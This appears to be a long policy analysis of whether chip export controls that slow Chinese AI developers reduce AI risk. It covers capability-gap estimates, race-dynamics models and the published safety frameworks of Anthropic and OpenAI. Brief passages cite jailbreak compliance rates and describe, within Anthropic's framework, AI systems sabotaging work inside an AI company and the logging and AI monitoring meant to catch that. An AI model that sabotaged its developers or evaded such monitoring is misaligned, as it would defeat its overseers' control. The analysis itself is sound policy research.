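# Comparing the Safety Practices of American and Chinese AI Developers as a Premise for Selective Slowing

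## Selective slowing, the developers concerned, and the gap between them

Selective slowing means delaying the AI progress of some developers while others continue. In the current debate, the aim is to slow Chinese companies but not American ones, mainly through American restrictions on the sale of advanced computer chips. Supporters often defend this as a way to reduce the risk from advanced AI, usually assuming that Chinese developers are more dangerous. The main alternative is mutual restraint, in which developers on both sides slow down or stop under shared terms. That requires rivals to reach an agreement and have some way of checking that everyone keeps it, whereas selective slowing requires only one government willing to act, which may explain some of its appeal.

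### How chip controls slow a developer

Developers need advanced chips to train a model and again every time a customer uses it. Training takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models or train less often. It also serves fewer paying customers, which leaves it less money for the next model.

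American export controls restrict the sale to China of AI chips and the equipment for making them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chip-making machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned sales of the very fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China and has access to roughly 16 times as much. The controls don't account for the whole gap. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, also points to a shortage of money: Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

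Chinese firms get around the export controls, which Washington has itself loosened at times. In January 2026 it approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, with a 25 per cent tariff. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls this reversal part of an erratic approach. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying, to protect its own chip industry. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese firms turned instead to Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits, and bought more than a million of them this year. Smugglers moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. But the biggest channel was renting servers. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring it home.

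The newest American rule targets the renting of advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight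 such chips each, as is common, their total would have been about three times the limit. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get one.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, and it had backed a bill in Congress to extend its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule appears to claim that wider authority without the bill. The rule's effect is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (late November) cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had delayed its releases for lack of chips, but it is far too early for test results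 to reflect the rule's effect.

Chatham House argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because developers can make up for missing chips with better algorithms. Chan argues that the earlier controls have slowed Chinese developers in the near term but are unlikely to stop them in the long run, and may have sped up China's own chip industry. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 per cent of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90 per cent or more before 2023. Some evidence suggests that enforcement works. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent after Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips. These facts fit Chan's view better than the view that controls simply fail. Selective slowing only requires a delay, though its length is much harder to estimate.

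### The developers, and some terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The American developers compared here, with their models in parentheses, are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). Two of the six Chinese developers are technology giants, Alibaba (Qwen) and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot. The other four are younger and smaller: DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM), formerly called Zhipu, Moonshot (Kimi) and MiniMax. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

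Most of the Chinese developers release their best models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own machines and modify it. Most of the top American models are closed, and customers can use them only through an app or a paid connection that the developer controls. Exceptions include Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which are open-weight, and Alibaba's larger Qwen 4, which is closed.

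A safeguard is a measure that keeps people from using a capable model harmfully, or keeps the model itself from acting harmfully. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious activity, and ban users. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that filters, monitoring and bans all depend on controlling access to the model, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights.

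A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or act harmfully on its own. In one of UK AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", the model starts with initial access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and tries to carry out a 32-step attack without help. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

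A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might commit to holding back any model that can finish an attack like that one until stronger safeguards are in place.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

The best-known figure is eight months, and it comes from the US government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the result on 1 May. Its method comes from the statistics of school exams, where it goes by the name of item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each test question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the question is

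pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability exactly equals the difficulty of a question solves it half the time. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 came out about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, a model roughly eight months older.

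The gap varied widely by subject. V4 scored 97 per cent on one set of competition mathematics, against 100 for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. It scored 44 per cent against 78 on PortBench, which requires rewriting a program in a different programming language, and 46 against 79 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, which is the main point of dispute about CAISI's estimate. DeepSeek's own selection makes V4 look about two months behind. CAISI replies that it committed to its suite in advance, without picking benchmarks by their results, and that the suite includes two tests whose questions aren't public, so developers can't easily train on them. That is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but outsiders can't check PortBench for themselves, and CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the outcome.

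Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates a smaller gap. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an analysis from October 2025. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their comparison doesn't separate models by country, but the top-scoring open models of 2026 in the table from Epoch AI (2026) are all Chinese. Epoch AI also compared models by country, using models up to December 2025, and found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

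The table also helps assess another complaint about CAISI. A commenter in a forum thread started by enraged_camel, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, objected that CAISI seemed to have missed GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, two other Chinese models from April. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, a little above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), which would put it five to eight months behind. Including it might have shortened CAISI's figure somewhat, but not to anywhere near DeepSeek's two months.

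Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is less precise than it looks. The average gap in score was 8 points, and Epoch finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, a rate at which 8 points would take nearly seven months. The discrepancy probably arises because the frontier jumps whenever a company releases a new model, so counting the months between release dates gives a different answer from reading off a trend line.

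UK AISI measured only hacking ability. In July 2026 it reported on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and compared open models with the closed models whose success rates were most similar. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one five months older. Both lagged further behind on long simulated attacks. On one of these, "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the strongest closed model on cyber. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Its overall estimate of the gap is four to seven months, which is still smaller than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

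V4-Pro is five months behind on short cyber tasks, more than seven on a long attack, and eight across CAISI's suite. The lag seems to grow as tasks get longer and less familiar. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open models can look strong while generalising less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with these developers, but the difference between CAISI's mathematics and PortBench results is consistent with his suggestion.

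Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, briefly cast doubt on all of these estimates. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, wrote that China had caught up. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, put it at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six, and thought its benchmark scores overstated its capabilities. He added that "the months are denser now". This qualifies every figure here, because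 a four-month lag is a larger gap in capability when it spans a big jump, such as the one UK AISI saw in closed models in April 2026, than when progress is slow.

The measurements from October and November 2026 seem to contradict each other at first. On 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent, down from about 9 per cent in May, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a general test, and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Stanford's AI Index had reported a similar gap of 2.7 per cent in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). But these percentages don't measure the gap in time. When the leading models all score near the top of a test, a difference of two or three points can hide many months of progress,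 as CAISI's mathematics results did for V4. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set can't fairly compare models from different eras.

The other recent figures show a wider gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier on Epoch's cyber index. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of many benchmarks, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It suggested that the overall gap could reach nine months. The nine-month figure deserves little weight because the article gives no method for it, seems to treat Barry's cyber result as a general one, and notes that Artificial Analysis had just added benchmarks on which Chinese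 models do slightly worse. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is about six months, give or take a couple of months.

The six-month gap is also smaller than the shortage of chips would predict. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that computing power alone should leave China about 13 months behind, and attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap. Several leading Chinese developers dispute that they owe their progress to distillation. Chan accepts that the copying is serious but thinks it explains only part of the progress, since Chinese developers also publish real advances. If the Institute for Progress is roughly right, American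 developers could slow their Chinese rivals considerably by guarding their own models better, whatever BIS does about chips.

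## What the premise says and when the argument needs it

The safety case for selective slowing combines four claims:

- Advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, either because people misuse it or because a system acts against its operators' intentions (loss of control).
- Chip export controls delay Chinese developers by long enough to matter.
- Chinese developers' systems are more dangerous than American ones.
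- The controls don't make anyone else's systems so much more dangerous that the benefit disappears.

If all four are true, slowing Chinese developers lowers the total risk. The safety case requires only a delay, so it can hold even if export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* The harder question is whether Chinese systems are more dangerous. That premise is about relative riskiness, meaning how much expected harm one developer's systems add compared with another's, over a stated period and for stated kinds of harm. Advocates of selective slowing seldom state the period or the harms, and some don't use the premise at all.

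### What advocates and critics argue

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made one of the best-known cases for the export controls on chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek had just released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. If China could get that many, he wrote, both countries would have such systems, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time, and they might make that lead last by using AI to build better AI.

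Amodei's essay supports export controls as a way to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance. He objects to the government that DeepSeek answers to, but says he doesn't see DeepSeek itself as an adversary and that its staff seem like smart, curious researchers. The essay makes no claim about DeepSeek's safety tests or safeguards, so it isn't evidence that Chinese developers are less careful.

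He brought up safety the next month in an interview with ChinaTalk. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry both that "what they build isn't safe" and that China would use it to dominate them. With a two-year lead, for example, American developers might spend six months making their own systems safe and still be ahead. He also said that DeepSeek's model had produced information about biological weapons more readily than practically any other model Anthropic had tested, though he didn't think the models of that time were dangerous in this way. He hoped that DeepSeek would copy Anthropic's safety methods.

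Anthropic continued to stress national security in its public case. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, states the safety premise outright. It says that growing concern about safety among Chinese researchers hasn't produced practices that match those of American companies. It cites a count in which three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. It also cites CAISI's finding that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for American models. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.) The paper still gives more space to authoritarian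 rule and military power than to safety practice.

By September 2026 Amodei wanted American developers to slow down too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he also urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he thought global pacing would need China's cooperation. His position therefore combines selective slowing with mutual restraint. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

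Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. The second question is awkward for Amodei because he also warns about loss of control in his own essay.

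Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler objects to the controls, arguing that they make sense only to someone who is very confident that superintelligence built in the United States would turn out well and less confident about superintelligence built in China. alesziegler finds the first belief unfounded and would prefer an international pause, which the controls make harder to reach because they antagonise Chinese leaders and give Washington a bigger lead to give up. alesziegler also lists three possible reasons for wanting the United States to win, of which only the first is a claim about safety practice: its AI might be safer, the world might be better off with an American victory even if both sides' systems were equally dangerous, or that victory might be worth having even if American AI were more dangerous.

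### Four meanings of "more dangerous"

The disagreement is hard to follow partly because "more dangerous" can mean at least four things, and a developer can be worse in one sense and better in another.

The premise can mean that one country's developers have worse safety practices than the other's at equal capability. Suppose an American and a Chinese company had the same model. Which company would test it more thoroughly, put stronger safeguards on it, and hold it back if the tests went badly? This reading compares how careful the companies are, regardless of how powerful their actual models are.

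It can also mean more total risk now, which depends on a company's capability and reach as well as its care. A careless company with a weak model may add less risk than a careful company with a strong one, and a gap of roughly six months makes this a realistic possibility.

Another measure is the risk that a developer adds per month of progress. Chip controls don't remove the models that Chinese companies already have, so this is the closest measure of what a delay prevents. A month of progress by the leading developer may create abilities that nobody had before, while a developer six months behind mostly reproduces abilities that another company already sells, which would suggest that the follower adds less risk. But a follower that publishes its weights also gives those abilities to people whom the leader's monitoring would have kept out, and that could easily outweigh the difference.

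Finally, it can mean worse intended use by whoever controls the system, where the system does what its controller asks and the request itself is harmful. Anthropic points to the Chinese state's use of AI to censor speech, hack foreign companies and agencies, and police ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. Good safety engineering doesn't help in these cases and can make them worse, because a reliable and obedient system is more useful to a secret police. In a January 2026 passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres and can influence up to hundreds of millions of users.

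### If one system decides the outcome

Whether the argument needs the premise depends on how AI would cause harm. Suppose first that one developer builds a system so powerful that it settles the outcome for everyone. Let p be the probability that this developer is American, r_A the probability of catastrophe if it is, and r_B the probability of catastrophe if it is Chinese. Then

risk = p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B

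All the numbers below are illustrative. Take r_A = 10 per cent and r_B = 15 per cent. If p is 0.80, the risk is 8 + 3 = 11 per cent. If chip controls raise p to 0.95, the risk falls to 9.5 + 0.75 = 10.25 per cent. The saving of 0.75 percentage points is the increase in p multiplied by the difference between the two developers:

saving = 0.15 × (15 − 10) = 0.75

In this model the argument needs the premise, because the saving is zero if r_A and r_B are equal, and the controls do harm if the American developer is the riskier one.

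A side effect of the controls that raised r_A from 10 to about 10.8 per cent would also return the total risk to 11 per cent. A supporter of the controls therefore has to show that Chinese developers are riskier by enough to outweigh the side effects, and that the controls change who gets there first. If American developers were already 95 per cent likely to get there first, even a perfect embargo would reduce the total risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

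Either r can include the risk from intended use as well as from accidents. If "catastrophe" covers a permanent dictatorship, Amodei's January 2025 essay is in effect an argument for a high r_B that does not rely on any view of DeepSeek's safeguards.

The model also shows where alesziegler's objection goes too far. Controls can lower the risk even if nobody is confident that American superintelligence would go well, because only the difference between r_A and r_B matters. If r_A and r_B were 50 and 55 per cent, the same change in p would cut the risk from 51 to 50.25 per cent. Someone who believed those figures should consider that reduction very small. An agreement that cut both risks by a tenth, with p still at 0.80, would bring the total down to 45.9 per cent. If the controls made such an agreement even moderately less likely, they could do more harm than good.

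Zvi Mowshowitz seems to be close to this position. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he discusses Amodei's claim that the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that developers can make the risks much worse by getting things wrong, but he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Someone who accepts this can still think Chinese practices are worse, but the comparison then matters less than the level of risk on both sides.

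### The buffer argument

Amodei's buffer works differently, because the lead is supposed to lower r_A. Suppose that both sides start at a risk of 15 per cent. Changing p alone then has no effect on the total risk. But if the controls give American developers enough time to bring their own risk down to 10 per cent, and p is 0.95, the total falls from 15 to 10.25 per cent. That saving of 4.75 points is more than six times the saving in the first example, and it doesn't require Chinese developers to have been more dangerous to begin with.

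The argument for selective slowing does require American developers to use their lead for safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a government racing to artificial general intelligence as one that prioritizes both slowing its competitors and avoiding anything that slows its own developers. Such a government would gain a lead but not use it for safety. The paper mainly addresses national self-interest, but adds that the same objections undermine the moral case for racing.

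The lead may also be too short. Amodei's example was a six-month pause with a two-year lead, but the actual lead in late 2026 is about six months, so the same pause would seem to use up all of it. It might not, because Chinese developers rely partly on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation, published techniques, stolen secrets and other ways of following that work. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American developers' computing power would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it.

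If that is right, American developers already have room for some caution, and the case for widening the gap first is weaker. It also means that p and the length of the delay depend on what American companies do, because they partly undo the controls when they publish or release more.

### If every capable system adds risk

Many harms don't depend on which developer is ahead. A criminal can use any sufficiently capable model to write malicious software, whether it is the best in the world or the tenth best. siliconranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends the controls on roughly these grounds, arguing that they reduce existential risk by limiting the spread of powerful AI. It draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where stopping new countries from getting the bomb helps even without cooperation on anything else.

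Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an American developer's systems add 1.0 unit of risk in every month of use and a Chinese developer's add 0.5. Delaying the Chinese developer's systems by eight months still avoids 8 × 0.5 = 4 units of risk, even though it is the safer of the two. So the argument doesn't strictly need the premise here, because any developer that adds some risk is worth delaying if nothing else changes.

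Something else may well change, though. If the controls make the American developer's systems 10 per cent riskier for 24 months, perhaps because the two sides stop sharing safety research, the cost is

0.10 × 1.0 × 24 = 2.4 units

and the controls still come out ahead. At 20 per cent the cost is 4.8 units and they do net harm. The break-even point is just under 17 per cent. A riskier Chinese developer would leave more room: at 1.5 units a month, the delay would save 12 units and the American systems could become up to 50 per cent riskier before the controls stopped paying.

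The argument also needs the premise to decide whom to slow. In this example, delaying the American developer by eight months would save 8 units, and delaying both would save 12. The reasoning about spread applies to every developer, and by itself would support slowing the riskiest one. siliconranch accepts something close to this, writing that people can agree that fewer hands on powerful AI is good but can't agree on whose hands they should be. In the same post, siliconranch also concedes that it isn't clear safety requires limiting China's current models, and suggests restricting chip sales while letting Chinese companies rent computing power under some monitoring. Zilan Qian, whose essay siliconranch is answering, objects to calling export controls "AI safety" because the label makes it harder to engage Chinese researchers on other safety issues.

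The saving of 4 units also assumes that risk builds up with time, so that eight fewer months of use means eight months' less harm by some fixed date. Some risks may instead come from reaching a capability at all. If the first widely available model that can help design a pandemic virus brings a 5 per cent chance that someone releases one, and this chance is the same whenever the model arrives, delay alone postpones the risk without reducing it.

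An expression in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of an AI race, makes a similar point about a developer's own decision to wait. The marginal value of delay is proportional to

D log π − λ′(τ) / (r + λ(τ))

where τ is the launch date, π is the developer's payoff, r is the discount rate and λ is the rate at which disaster strikes after the launch. The first part is the proportional change in the payoff from launching later. The second part favours waiting only if λ′ is negative, meaning that a later launch is a safer one. Somebody has to use the time to make it safer.

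In cybersecurity, defenders can use early access to a model to fix flaws before attackers get an equivalent one. Anthropic's *2028* reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025 after getting early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. If attackers get an equivalent model eight months later, many of those bugs will already be fixed. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but the mechanism is plausible. It is harder to see how anyone could make comparable progress against a new virus in eight months.

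### Races in which developers choose how careful to be

Both calculations take the riskiness of each developer as given. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) tried to explain it. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

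Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. The cut also adds a risk of ε/n, because the team would have won one time in n anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ/(e·n)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both mean less safety. With μ and e equal to 1, a race among eleven companies (as many as the five American and six Chinese developers compared here) gives s = 0.09. Knocking the six Chinese companies out of the race would raise it to 0.20. These levels aren't forecasts, but they show a benefit from selective slowing even though all the teams are equally careful by nature.

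The situation in 2026, with test results published for nearly every model, is closer to the version in which every team knows every capability. What matters there is the lead Δ of the best team over the second-best. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. The two values are equal at

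s = Δ/e

and the leader can be that safe without tempting the second team to overtake. This is Amodei's buffer in a formula: the bigger the lead, the safer the leader. With e = 0.5, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. If the policy that widens the lead also doubles the enmity to 1, safety is back at 0.4.

Selective slowing may not widen the relevant lead, because Δ is the distance to the nearest rival of any nationality. In early 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies at or near the frontier and one Chinese company. With the Chinese companies now about six months behind, the nearest rival of a leading American developer is probably another American developer, and delaying DeepSeek doesn't slow that rival. Amodei answered in the interview that one law can bind all the American companies. The buffer argument therefore needs such a law,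 or at least an agreement among those companies. Someone could also reply that a Chinese company in fifth place exerts more pressure than an American one in second, because enmity is greater between American and Chinese developers than among American ones. Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity as a possible refinement but don't work it out.

Their model has two further lessons for the premise. In a third version, where each team knows only its own capability, safety rises in proportion to it:

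s(x) = x/(e·n − e + 1)

where x is the team's capability, again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability 0.8 chooses safety 0.4, while a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2. The weaker team takes fewer precautions because it is behind, and would take more if the positions were reversed. Evidence that Chinese developers are careless today might partly reflect their position in the race. If so, slowing them further could make them more careless.

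The model also uses separate variables for safety practice, s, and intended use, e. The claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger is mostly a claim that e is high. In every version of the model, a higher e means less safety, or at best no change. So if American developers come to believe that losing to China is as bad as a catastrophe, they will accept more risk of catastrophe to avoid losing.

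The safety case for selective slowing depends on whom an AI disaster would hurt. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in Armstrong's model hurts all the teams equally. That assumption fits loss of control over a very powerful system better than it fits most cyberattacks. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes nearly the opposite. In its model, safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly than unsafe ones, and the risk falls only on the unsafe developers. If AI harms worked this way, Americans would have little safety reason to slow a reckless Chinese company, since China would bear the consequences. But harm from a downloadable model isn't confined to one country, so the shared-disaster assumption seems better for misuse of open weights as well as for loss of control.

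The prospect of a shared disaster needn't make anyone cautious, however. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a large enough prize for coming first leads the players to race however big the catastrophe is. The value of waiting ordinarily rises with the harm a mistake would do, but the prospect of coming second reduces that value. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, but they conclude that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Neither result can decide the matter by itself, but they suggest that whether mutual restraint is a realistic alternative depends heavily on how large the advantage of coming first would be.

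### The evidence that each meaning calls for

Showing that Chinese developers have worse practices at equal capability requires comparing models of similar strength and age under the same tests, as well as what each company promised, tested and disclosed before release. CAISI's figures of 94 and 8 per cent are relevant but come from one DeepSeek model and one common kind of jailbreak. They don't show whether other Chinese developers do better, or how well an American company's safeguards would work if anyone could download and modify its model.

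The total risk a developer poses now depends on scale. The relevant evidence is what each developer's best models can do, how many people use them, how the company uses them internally before release, and what has already gone wrong. Incident counts can mislead, because a company that looks for failures and publishes them will appear worse than one that does neither.

The risk per month of progress is the hardest of the four to measure and the most useful for judging chip controls. A snapshot of today's models isn't enough to estimate it, because it depends on what the next Chinese model would let people do that existing models don't, whether the company's safeguards are improving as fast as its capabilities, and whether defenders would use a delay to prepare. The value of a delay could also vary with the kind of harm. A few extra months might help a lot with patching software but hardly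 at all against a biological weapon.

Jailbreak rates and safety frameworks are very weak evidence of intended use. The relevant evidence is what each government can legally demand from its developers, how it has used AI so far, and what could stop it from doing worse. The same questions apply to the American government and, if Amodei's own ranking is right, to American AI companies.

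## Published safety frameworks and voluntary commitments

A commitment is a public promise specific enough that an outsider could tell if the company broke it. A promise to publish a risk report at least every six months qualifies, but a promise to take safety seriously does not, because nothing would count as a breach. Practice is what the company does, which may be more or less than it promised. A company can promise to test every model and then skip one, or test every model without having promised to. Only practice affects how dangerous a system is, but outsiders see little of it, so people who compare American and Chinese developers often compare their promises instead.

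### The American frameworks

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), calls for stronger protection for four capabilities, none of which concerns cyberattacks. The first is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The second is the ability to stand in for the few experts who can design new ones. The third concerns AI systems with so much access to sensitive work, most likely inside an AI company, that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth is the automation of AI research.

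Anthropic defines the fourth threshold most precisely. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research plausibly explains a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and a doubled pace would bring 9 × 9 = 81 times. In July 2026 Anthropic adopted a less demanding reading of this definition, under which the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it by as much. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to catch runaway acceleration.

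For each capability, Anthropic sets out its own plan alongside a stronger recommendation for the whole industry. Once AI can automate AI research, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state or the company's own staff, including its chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic's own plan for that stage is to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for trouble, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the findings. It writes that it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

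Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk is acceptable. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Outside reviewers are guaranteed a role only when a model has crossed the fourth threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for a review. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe.

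Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access much like an employee's. This could provide a stronger check than published reports, because an embedded evaluator can notice a skipped test, which a reader of the reports usually can't.

OpenAI's main framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a different list of triggers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. A High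 model needs strong safeguards before release. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

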